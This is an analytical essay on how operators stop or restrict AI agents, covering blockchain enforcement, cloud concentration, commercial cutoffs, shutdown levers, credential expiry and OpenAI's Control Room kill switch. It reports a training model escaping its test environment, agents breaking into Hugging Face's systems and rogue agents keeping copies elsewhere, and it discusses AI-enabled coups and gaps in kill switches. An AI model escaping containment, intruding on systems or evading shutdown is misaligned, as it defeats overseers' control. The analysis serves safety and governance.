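AgentCity shows how much enforcement among agents can depend on the host. An automatic monitor freezes any task in which an agent departs too far from its usual behaviour, and a panel of at least five people decides what happens next. But Ruan and Zhang point out that a malicious program could suppress part of the freeze, because the program and the monitor share servers outside the blockchain. Their guarantees assume that nobody has compromised those servers, that the logs are complete, and that four "clerk" agents, which come with the system and run its registration and lawmaking, are trustworthy.

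The planned experiment will put 200 agents through 200 rounds under four regimes: no rules, rules in the agents' instructions, rules in smart contracts, and contracts backed by stakes and judges. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents will join, five of them as a voting bloc. Comparing the second regime with the third should show whether agents comply more when the rules are in smart contracts than when they are only in instructions. However, a fixed program stands in for the human judges, and Ruan and Zhang leave attacks on the infrastructure out of scope, so the experiment will not settle whether an operator's refusal to cooperate matters.

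Supporters of self-enforcement can answer that agents can depend on a machine without being ruled by its owner, just as a court can rent a building without the landlord deciding its cases. Hosting can also be spread out, as in AULA, where the checks run on each party's own systems and only the registry is shared. This is a fair reply about everyday enforcement, but whoever controls the machines can still cut off access to them. Pavel Curtis still had that power at LambdaMOO after he had given up judging anyone.

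### When the rules run on a blockchain

A blockchain is the most serious attempt to keep any single operator from controlling the infrastructure. Its computers, called nodes, belong to many different people, and none of them can change a smart contract alone, so no single company can seize or release a deposit that the contract holds. But the people who run the nodes are still operators, and together they choose the software that determines which record counts.

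In 2016 they used that power to undo a theft. The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and investors had put in ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million. In June an attacker noticed that the contract paid out a withdrawal before updating the investor's balance. By requesting the money again before each update, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. The contract's rules prevented the attacker from moving the ether for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response.

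Some argued that the code was the whole agreement, so the attacker had not broken it, but most of the community disagreed. Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and on 20 July most of the people running the network adopted the new version. A minority refused and continued the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether.

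This change, known as the DAO fork, shows that code enforces rules only while enough operators keep running it. It also shows how hard it is to get operators to change it, since nobody could order the change, it took nearly five weeks, and those who objected kept a working blockchain of their own. A seller that cheats once a minute would take about 50,000 payments in that time, so a fork is too slow for ordinary offences, which the contracts have to handle automatically.

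Two further limits apply to agents. First, AgentCity would run on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply than a main blockchain and reports the results to it. On many such networks, one company runs the program that orders transactions, so AgentCity may depend on far fewer operators than people would expect of a blockchain. Second, a smart contract can take an agent's deposit but cannot stop its model, which runs on ordinary servers outside the blockchain.

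### Who carries out the operator's order

Supporters of self-enforcement raise a deeper objection that the operator depends on norms too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz set out the general problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* People who design rules often assume that someone will enforce them, but enforcers have their own interests and may take bribes or ignore violations. A full account of a system of rules therefore has to include the choices of the enforcers and of whoever watches them.

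Kaushik Basu, also an economist, takes this further in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). A new speed limit works by changing what people expect of each other, since it gives nobody any new physical power. A driver slows down because she expects an officer to stop her, and the officer stops her because he expects trouble from his superiors if he does not. The superiors have similar expectations about other people. Hobbes made the same point in *Behemoth*, writing that the power of the mighty "hath no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people".

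The same is true of an order to cut off the cheating seller. A manager at the cloud company decides to close the account and an engineer enters the command. Guards keep strangers away from the machines, suppliers keep serving the company, and the police will come if somebody resists. Each acts partly because they expect the others to. If the engineers refuse and nobody will replace them, the manager's order has no more force than a bad review, so this sanction, like any other, is not final by itself.

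Defenders of the operator view can accept all of this and reply that closing an account requires far fewer people to cooperate than enforcing a norm does. Suppose the marketplace expels the seller's firm and asks the other 199 firms to stop dealing with it. If each firm independently has a 99 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 14 percent. If closing the firm's cloud account takes three equally reliable employees, the chance of success is 97 percent. Closing its accounts at both clouds would take six employees, and the chance of success would be 94 percent.

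How much this matters depends on what the agent needs. A boycott can hurt without being complete, since a seller that loses 197 of its 199 possible customers is nearly out of business. But an agent that needs only one accomplice will probably find one among 199 firms, and then the switch is a much stronger sanction. The calculation also depends on employees deciding independently, but engineers who object to an order often object together. The switch is also easier to misuse than a boycott, because three employees are easier to bribe, deceive or command than 199 firms.

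## The case that concentrated control is the greater danger

People who see concentrated control as the greater danger point out that three employees who can stop a cheating seller can also stop an honest one. They argue that as agents take over purchasing, customer service and programming, a company that can shut down any agent can rule everyone who depends on agents. The company gained this power by selling users a service, and neither the users nor the agents chose it to govern them.

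The threat of shutdown also works best on people who have done nothing wrong. A firm that runs its whole business through agents would lose a great deal in a shutdown, so it will usually give way when an infrastructure operator charges it more or demands its data. A rogue agent with copies elsewhere can ignore the same threat.

The operator's power matters even if the operator never uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. For example, a slave with a kind master still has to keep the master in a good mood. On this view, a firm whose agents run at a provider's discretion is less free than one with enforceable rights, however well the provider behaves.

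### Lords of the server

The media scholar Nathan Schneider calls this kind of rule "implicit feudalism" in *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* (2022). Whoever starts a group on a site such as Facebook or Reddit can delete posts and expel members, who have no vote and cannot remove the founder. Administrators have absolute power within their own group, subject to the platform company's rules, and the main check on a bad one is that members can leave. Schneider traces the pattern to the bulletin boards of the 1980s, which often ran on a hobbyist's home computer. The computer's owner decided who could dial in, and later software kept the same permissions after the technical reason for them had gone.

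LambdaMOO fits this description. Agent societies would add more layers of lords. A marketplace's owner has power over its sellers but may depend on a model provider, which rents its machines from a cloud company. Schneider's history suggests that much of this arrangement is habit, and that a platform could include juries and elections by default. LambdaMOO's players did get ballots, but they still needed a wizard to carry out the results.

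In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper points out that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. It warns that sufficiently capable AI could replace them. It identifies three dangers: AI workforces that are loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that others can't detect, and exclusive access by a few people to the most powerful capabilities.

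Basu's argument that every order depends on people willing to carry it out is less reassuring if agents can replace those people. An engineer can refuse to close an account, but if agents run the data centre and obey only its chief executive, nobody is left to refuse. A company that withdrew powerful agents from everyone else while keeping its own would also create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Their argument relies on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups, since nobody has yet staged a coup with AI. It also requires agents far more capable and trusted than those needed to run a marketplace.

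### How few operators there are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chip sales, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) shows that the five companies' capital expenditure reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

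Owning chips does not by itself give a company control over other people's agents, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Meta as having no cloud division, so Meta has no cloud customers to cut off, and the other owners use many of their chips for their own products and research. The estimate covers only specialised AI chips, while much of an agent's software can run on ordinary processors.

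The ownership figure understates the cloud companies' power in one respect. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A cloud company that cut off either of them could disable a great many agents whose owners had never dealt with it, though it would also lose one of its biggest customers. Some cloud providers also compete with their customers. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, now rents computing to both Anthropic and Google.

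Cloud revenue is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds 4 percent each for Oracle and Alibaba, 3 for SpaceX and 2 each for Anthropic and CoreWeave. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of each firm's percentage share. These shares give 1,342, and the remaining small firms would raise that to perhaps 1,400. Under American merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated only above 1,800.

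That measure reflects how much choice a customer has before signing a contract. A firm whose data and software are tied to one cloud may need months to leave, and until then its provider has nearly the power of a monopolist. The revenue figures also cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of the total. They do show that the ranking can change. Amazon's share fell by three points in a year while Google's rose by three, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

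Model providers are the smallest group. Epoch AI's study of chip users covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The first three supply the models for nearly all the agent products in Staufer and colleagues' survey. The count of five excludes Chinese developers and the many open-weight models that an agent could use for easier work. The leading developers' share of the world's chips does not measure their power over agents. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, but an agent that needs Claude cannot replace it with computing power alone.

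Location may matter as much as ownership, because a government can give the same order to five rival companies in its country. About 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Cursor's new owner

Cursor is a programming tool whose agents write code using models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

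OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company decided to withdraw its models from Cursor partly because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI also felt a new responsibility for how customers would use Astra, its next model. Its contract let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but would supply no new models during that period.

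None of these reasons concerned anything Cursor's agents had done. The technology site tbreak quoted Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, complaining that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI also sells a competing coding agent, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool.

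The cutoff would have been partial. Developers asking for help with code could have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists uses this would not have covered, including automated tasks and agents that run in the background or in the cloud. The agents that work with the least supervision would therefore have had to change models.

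On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, under which the tool, now called Grok Build, offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections over the use of its models and their output. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* says OpenAI did not explain its change of mind and repeats unconfirmed guesses that it wanted more revenue before going public.

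OpenAI never carried out its threat, though it may have gained something by making it. Outsiders can't tell whether the threat helped enforce a contract by securing substantial new protections or served as a bargaining tool in a dispute settled with money. The developers who relied on Cursor had no part in the negotiations.

Anthropic went further in June 2025, when it cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, another coding tool, with less than a week's notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic had limited computing capacity to share among its customers. The OpenAI deal fell through, and Windsurf regained access in July after Cognition bought it instead.

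### Blocked software and suspended users

Model providers have also acted against agent software written by others. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside programs such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, from using customers' flat-rate Claude subscriptions. These programs had identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as its own coding tool. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said they broke the terms of service and produced unusual traffic that made faults hard to diagnose. He acknowledged that automatic filters had mistakenly banned some users' accounts and said the company was reversing those bans.

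Google followed in February by suspending paying users of Antigravity, its coding product, who had connected their accounts to OpenClaw. Several complained that they had received no warning. Varun Mohan, who led the product, said such heavy use was degrading the service for everyone else. He promised a way to regain access for people who had not known they were breaking the rules.

Both companies had a plausible reason to exclude outside software, since an agent running all day on a flat-rate plan can use far more computing than its owner pays for. Customers could still run it by paying for each request, so the dispute was partly about price. But each company wrote the rule, judged breaches and carried out the sanction, while selling a product that competed with the software it excluded.

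### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's best-known cutoff involved a state. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees were already protesting the company's Israeli contracts, and later that month protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

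On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report. The reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, because its privacy commitments did not allow them to read the customer's data.

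Some people saw Microsoft finally enforcing its own rules, and others saw it giving in to a campaign. Both readings are plausible, because Microsoft had the rule all along but acted only after the press coverage and protests. The case concerned stored recordings more than agents, but a cloud company would face the same difficulty with an agent whose data it had promised not to read. The sanction also came late. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first article, and that sources expected the data to go to Amazon.

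### Four complaints with different remedies

Such episodes involve separate complaints, though critics often treat them all as abuses of concentrated power. An operator acts arbitrarily when it stops an agent without a rule, a reason or a hearing. The mistaken bans on Claude users come closest to this, whereas OpenAI gave Cursor reasons and 11 weeks' notice. Audits and appeals could reduce arbitrary use of power even if there were only one operator.

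They would do less about commercial self-interest, because an operator can write its published rules to suit itself and then follow them exactly. Windsurf is the clearest example, since Kaplan openly said the likely buyer was the problem. The traditional remedy is a duty to serve competitors, which many countries have imposed on railways and telephone companies. Such a duty would need an exception for customers who break the rules, and OpenAI would presumably have invoked that exception against SpaceX.

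Outsiders can put political pressure on an operator. Campaigners pressed Microsoft to act, and a government might press a company to cut off the agents of the government's critics. Adding competitors helps little if the same government can press them all.

The last complaint, a single point of failure, requires no bad motive. On 20 October 2025 a fault in the automated system that manages addresses for one of Amazon's databases in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, Signal and several British banks for much of the day. Any agent that depended on the same machines stopped too. Planned changes can have a similar effect. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-5 and o3 models on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), and software that still calls them will get an error. OpenAI gave six months' notice, but an agent whose owner missed it will stop just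 as if OpenAI had banned it. The remedy is to keep a spare provider and regularly practise switching to it.

### Competition protects the guilty too

Defenders of operators can accept all four complaints and still think that spreading control would be worse. Each additional independent operator might keep a harmful agent running, out of greed, carelessness or honest disagreement about the evidence. The defenders add that a few competing operators can discipline one another, because a company that treats customers badly will lose them.

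Cursor's case gives the second claim some support. Truell said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5 percent of Cursor's business, and Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing for Claude models in Cursor. A supplier has little power over a customer that can replace it so easily, whatever the contract allows. Small customers have less protection, since no rival supplier publicly promises to help a subscriber who loses an account.

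The two parts of this defence conflict, though. Competition protects honest customers by letting them move to another provider, but dishonest customers can move too. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, it used the same freedom that made OpenAI's threat bearable for Cursor. Competition may even make operators more lenient, since a cloud company known for quick shutdowns will scare away good customers as well as bad ones.

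Operators could share evidence about agents, so that all of them refuse an agent proven to have cheated but any of them will host one that was cut off over a commercial dispute. This would help if the evidence were good. But with a shared blacklist, one company's mistake would lead every operator to refuse an agent, and a government would need to corrupt only one list to get the same result.

### When any one operator can stop an agent, and when all must agree

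The trade-off can be stated exactly. Suppose that *n* operators judge an agent independently. Each decides to stop a harmful agent with probability *q* and, by mistake or for selfish reasons, a harmless one with probability *f*. If any one operator may stop an agent, the chances of a stop are

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ for a harmful agent and 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ for a harmless one.

If all must agree, they are *q*ⁿ and *f*ⁿ. Adding operators therefore makes wrongful stops more common under the first rule and harmful agents more likely to escape under the second. The table shows the results for the imaginary marketplace of 1,000 agents with one cheat, using five operators, with *q* at 90 percent and *f* at 5 percent.

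| Who can stop an agent | Chance that the cheat keeps running | Chance that an honest agent is stopped | Honest agents stopped, out of 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 22.6% | About 226 |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% | About 1 |
| All five together | 41% | 0.00003% | Almost certainly none |

With these numbers, letting any one operator stop an agent is better than requiring all five to agree, but only if letting one cheating agent escape does more harm than about 550 wrongful stops. That is unlikely for an agent that sells market research but quite possible for one that attacks hospitals.

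Requiring three of the five looks far better than both, but that depends on the operators making mistakes independently. If all five use the same faulty detection software or obey the same government, they will stop the same honest agents, and no voting rule will help. Three operators also can't outvote the other two unless the system gives them joint control of the switch. At present, a cloud company that disagrees with its competitors can keep serving the agent.

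In practice, which rule applies depends on which providers the agent needs. An agent that can use only one cloud and one model provider needs both, so either can stop it. With the same probabilities, the two would stop a harmful agent 99 percent of the time and a harmless one about 10 percent of the time. If the agent can switch freely among the marketplace's two clouds and three model providers, stopping it takes a refusal by both clouds or by all three model providers. Wrongful stops then fall to about 0.3 percent, but 5 percent of harmful agents keep running instead of 1 percent. That seems like a good tradeoff, but it gets worse as the number of providers grows. With ten clouds and ten model providers, there are almost no wrongful stops, but 42 percent of harmful agents keep running.

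## How access revocation and shutdown work, and how fast

An operator can usually do something milder than switching an agent off, such as taking away one of its tools or cutting off one account while leaving others running. The speed of a restriction matters as much as its scope, since an agent that acts every second can do a lot between the decision to stop it and the moment it stops.

### Seven levers, from one tool to a whole model

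The software around an agent's model, called a harness, determines what the agent can do, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The narrowest way to stop an agent is to delete one permission, either from the harness or from the tool's list of approved users. Deleting it from the tool's list is safer, because blocking the agent then doesn't depend on software that the agent's owner controls.

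Revoking an agent's credential cuts the agent off from every system that accepts it. Suspending a customer's account shuts out everything the customer runs under it, often including agents that did nothing wrong. After losing a marketplace account, an agent can still reason and plan, and may look for another way to reach its goal.

A model provider can instead refuse inference. The agent then makes no new decisions, but the harness is an ordinary program and keeps running. It may send an email that the model scheduled an hour ago, or retry an order that failed. Network isolation leaves programs on the machine running but blocks their messages to other machines. If the model runs on a provider's servers, isolation also cuts the agent off from the model. Security teams often isolate a machine before turning it off, because a shutdown erases its working memory, which may hold evidence of what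 the agent was doing.

Stopping a machine ends every program on it. In a September 2025 speech covered by TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that today's safety software assumes "that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He did not claim that operators can't, but he wanted to make sure they can, and he called for real-time kill switches inside AI clusters.

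The broadest measure is to withdraw a model version through the deployment pipeline. The provider's servers then load a different version, usually the previous one, which changes the agents of every customer who used the withdrawn version.

| Lever | What stops | What continues | What the operator can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool permission | The agent's use of that tool | All its other work, including similar actions through other tools | The permission, at once |
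| Revoke a credential | Access to every system that checks it | The agent's program, and access to any system that has not yet learned of the revocation | Access, by issuing a new credential |
| Suspend an account | Everything that needs the account | Work the agent has already handed to other companies | The account and its data, unless the operator has deleted them |
| Refuse inference | New decisions by the model | The harness, scheduled tasks and scripts the model wrote earlier | Inference; the agent resumes if the harness saved its place |
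| Isolate the network | Messages in and out | Programs inside the isolated machine | The connection, with memory and files intact |
| Stop the machine | Every program on it | Copies elsewhere and instructions already sent | Whatever the programs saved to disk |
| Withdraw a model version | Every agent's use of that version on the provider's servers | Agents on other versions, and any copies outside the provider's control | The version, by deploying it again |

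Broad interventions can also go wrong in ways that narrow ones don't. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, where an old function began sending orders without stopping. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff responded by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function started there too. Within about 45 minutes Knight had traded 397 million shares, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight's software was not an AI agent, but a model provider that withdraws a version quickly also has to know that the replacement is safe and that every server has it.

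### What a stop does not undo

None of the seven levers undoes what an agent has already done. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, because the other system already has it. Someone has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped. Likewise, if an agent has altered customer records, stopping it does not restore them.

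A bank may be able to cancel a payment that is still queued. Once the money has reached the recipient, the only remedy is for the recipient to pay it back, which they may refuse to do. A confirmed cryptocurrency transfer is even harder to reverse, because no bank can do it for the sender. The DAO's investors recovered their ether only because most of the people running Ethereum agreed to change the software.

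*Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, proposed dividing a long database transaction into steps and giving each step a compensating action, such as cancelling a flight booking if the hotel is full. Something must still be running to carry out that action. If an operator switches off an agent that has booked the flight but not yet tried the hotel, nobody cancels the flight unless another program or person has a record of the booking and permission to cancel it. A good way to stop an agent that handles money is therefore to block new commitments while leaving some way to complete or reverse existing ones.

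Restarting an agent carries risks too. Gulf News warns that the original problem may continue if a business restarts an agent before checking its unfinished transactions and scheduled work. An agent that resumes from saved notes may also repeat a payment if the notes end just before the payment went through.

### Why credentials should expire

Revoking a credential often doesn't take effect immediately. Many credentials are signed tokens, which contain the holder's permissions and an expiry time. A system that receives one can verify the signature without contacting the service that issued it. This makes checking fast and keeps it working when the issuer is down, but the system may still accept a token that the issuer has revoked.

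Short-lived credentials limit the damage an agent can do after its access is revoked. Suppose the cheating seller in the imaginary marketplace takes one payment a minute, and a revocation takes six hours to reach every system that accepts its credential. With a key that never expires, the seller can take another 360 payments. With a token that lasts ten minutes, it can take at most ten, and about five on average, because the revocation will usually come partway through the token's life. The agent keeps its access until the revocation arrives or the token expires, whichever happens first.

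Letting a token expire cuts off an agent only if the issuer refuses to renew it. Many agents also hold a longer-lived credential that they exchange for fresh tokens, so an administrator who revokes the token but not that credential stops the agent for ten minutes at most. Anyone who steals the longer-lived credential can also obtain new tokens.

Very short token lifetimes increase the issuer's workload and make agents more vulnerable to its outages. If the marketplace's 1,000 agents use ten-minute tokens, the issuer must renew 100 tokens a minute, and if it fails for longer than ten minutes, all the agents stop. Vendors compromise by using longer lifetimes. Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its identity service, gives access tokens a default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. It says Entra can also notify some services of a revocation almost at once, though the notice can take up to 15 minutes.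 An agent that acts once a second can take 900 actions in 15 minutes and 5,400 in 90.

### Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes a system for stopping models in the company's research infrastructure. It covers all research inference, including agents that OpenAI is training or testing. The order to stop works by refusing inference, which does not require the agent or its harness to cooperate.

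ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the process in detail.

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room and requests an identifier, which links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.
2. The job attaches its identifier to every request for model output. Each request goes to an inference engine, which is the model running on its chips.
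3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has authorisation, and only then produces the output.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped. The job's code keeps running and can keep sending requests.
5. At the next check, Control Room denies authorisation and the engine refuses the request.

One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A stop order applies to the job's identifier, so it cuts that job off from every model at once. Other jobs on the same engines keep running, whereas turning off a machine would stop them too.

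OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the job code themselves and change it often. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI considered this code too scattered to hold critical safety protections, whereas inference passes through a few uniform code paths. With the check in the engines, an experiment loses its model even if its own stopping code is faulty. The protection fails if somebody starts an engine without the check, by accident or on purpose. Diario TI says that OpenAI continuously searches for such engines with both agents and ordinary programs, but any engine the search misses remains outside the protection.

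The job loses its model at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order. The delay arises because the engine caches approvals, meaning that it stores and reuses them instead of checking every request. If an engine receives 1,000 requests a second from one job and reuses each approval for 30 seconds, it checks once instead of 30,000 times, but during that time it may act on an approval that is no longer valid. A cached approval is in effect a very short-lived credential, with the same trade-off between traffic and delay. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

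Control Room also fails closed. If the service breaks or somebody disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. Web browsers have often done the opposite, accepting the certificate that identifies a website when they could not check whether it had been revoked. Adam Langley, then an engineer at Google, wrote in 2012 that such checks were like "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who could block the check could keep using a revoked certificate.

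The drawback of failing closed is that one fault can stop all the research that depends on the service. OpenAI applied this design to its frontier models first. When it announced Control Room, it expected to extend the design to its other research jobs within days.

The system does not cover the models that OpenAI serves to customers, which Raj says have separate systems for taking down deployments. OpenAI has not published how quickly those work, so the 35-second figure is weak evidence of how fast it could stop a customer's agent in a marketplace. Within research, the job's other software, presumably including programs the model started earlier, may keep running after the model stops producing output.

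All the evidence comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures for how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms. Outsiders have good reason to believe the design is sound, but they can't tell how well it works in an emergency.

### Two and a half hours in September

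The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the stopping time, which is

stopping time = detection + decision + propagation.

An incident two months before the announcement shows how much the first two parts can matter. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached an outside chatbot, which its closed test environment should have prevented. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, Diario TI reports, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. According to NDTV, OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

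The table compares the September run with three ways it might have gone, assuming for illustration that an agent takes one action a second. At that rate, it can take 35 actions in 35 seconds and 9,000 in two and a half hours. The two middle rows use Control Room's maximum delay, and the last assumes that OpenAI has removed the delay. Two rows also assume that a person takes 30 minutes to decide.

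| Case | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September run | 15 minutes | About 2 hours 33 minutes, including the manual stop | Included in the decision | About 10,000 |
| Automatic stop order | 15 minutes | None | 35 seconds | 935 |
| Person decides | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 2,735 |
| Person decides, no delay afterwards | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | None | 2,700 |

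When a person decides on the stop, cutting propagation time from 35 seconds to zero would prevent 35 actions, or about 1 percent. Halving the decision time would prevent 900. Propagation time matters more when a monitor can order the stop by itself, and when a job runs many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies, each acting once a second, could take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds.

Control Room would have helped in September only if a person or program had ordered it to act. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement does not explicitly present the system as a response to that run, though it mentions the run as an example of what its monitor can catch. The announcement does not say how long an order takes to reach Control Room after a monitor or person notices a problem.

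Under a separate OpenAI rule, as Gulf News describes it, staff should pause the activity behind one of the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The run would have stopped about two hours sooner if this rule had covered the September alert and staff had followed it. However, reviewers who are busy or unsure will also pause harmless runs. That is acceptable when a pause merely delays an experiment, but it might not be when the agent controls a hospital's ventilation.

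### Isolation, restarts and drills

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on containing agents in August 2026. According to Gulf News, the guidance says that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that operators may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. An agent cut off from its model can't make new decisions, but scripts it has already started may keep running. Restricting network access prevents those scripts from reaching other systems.

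The NCSC also recommends that operators give an agent access only to the resources its task requires, behind several layers of protection, and watch for attempts to gain more. An agent that can review invoices but not pay them needs a much simpler emergency stop.

A company can cut off access broadly and then restore it piece by piece, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI paused frontier model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some needed further changes first. OpenAI says the stronger security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

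The September run led OpenAI to pause training a second time. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. This narrower restriction, aimed at the route that had caused the trouble, replaced the complete stop.

An operator can test its controls for stopping agents by running drills. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. It advises holding the drill before giving agents access to real systems, and including agents that work as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

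The article says that agents should "obey an order to stop", but a drill that measures only obedience would prove little, because an agent that replies that it has stopped may have left a script running, and one that obeys in a test may not obey later. In a better drill, the agent or a test program in its place keeps sending requests after the order, and the operator checks whether the tools, the model server and the network refuse them. The measured shutdown time should end when the last request takes effect anywhere, not when the dashboard shows that the agent is off.

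Drills should cover recovery as well. Gulf News calls for independent tests of how well staff detect a problem, contain it and restore services. It also advises businesses to agree in advance who can order a stop and who can approve a restart. Giving these powers to different people guards against hasty restarts, since the team that wants its agent back is a poor judge of whether the danger has passed. But anyone trusted to stop an agent should be able to do so alone, because waiting for a second approval will delay the stop.

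### The narrowest lever for the cheating seller

The narrowest effective sanction against the cheating seller is to remove its permission to accept new orders. The marketplace runs the payment system, so it can do this without asking a cloud company or model provider, and it already has the buyers' complaints. The other 999 agents keep trading. The seller can still deliver the reports it owes or refund the buyers, which it could not do if the marketplace had it switched off.

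This fails if the selling agent can do the same harm another way. For example, it might use the marketplace's messages to persuade buyers to pay it elsewhere. The marketplace should then revoke the agent's credential for the whole site. If the firm re-enters the agent under a new name, the marketplace is justified in suspending the firm's account, although that also stops the firm's other four agents. The model provider has a role only if the agent goes on cheating people outside the marketplace. If the firm gave each agent its own key to the model, the provider can cut off that agent alone. If all five share a key, revoking it cuts off the other four as well.

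Withdrawing the model version would be disproportionate here, since it could stop about 332 other agents because of one dishonest seller. Withdrawal would make sense if dozens of unrelated firms' agents started cheating in the same way after an update, because the model would then be the likely cause.

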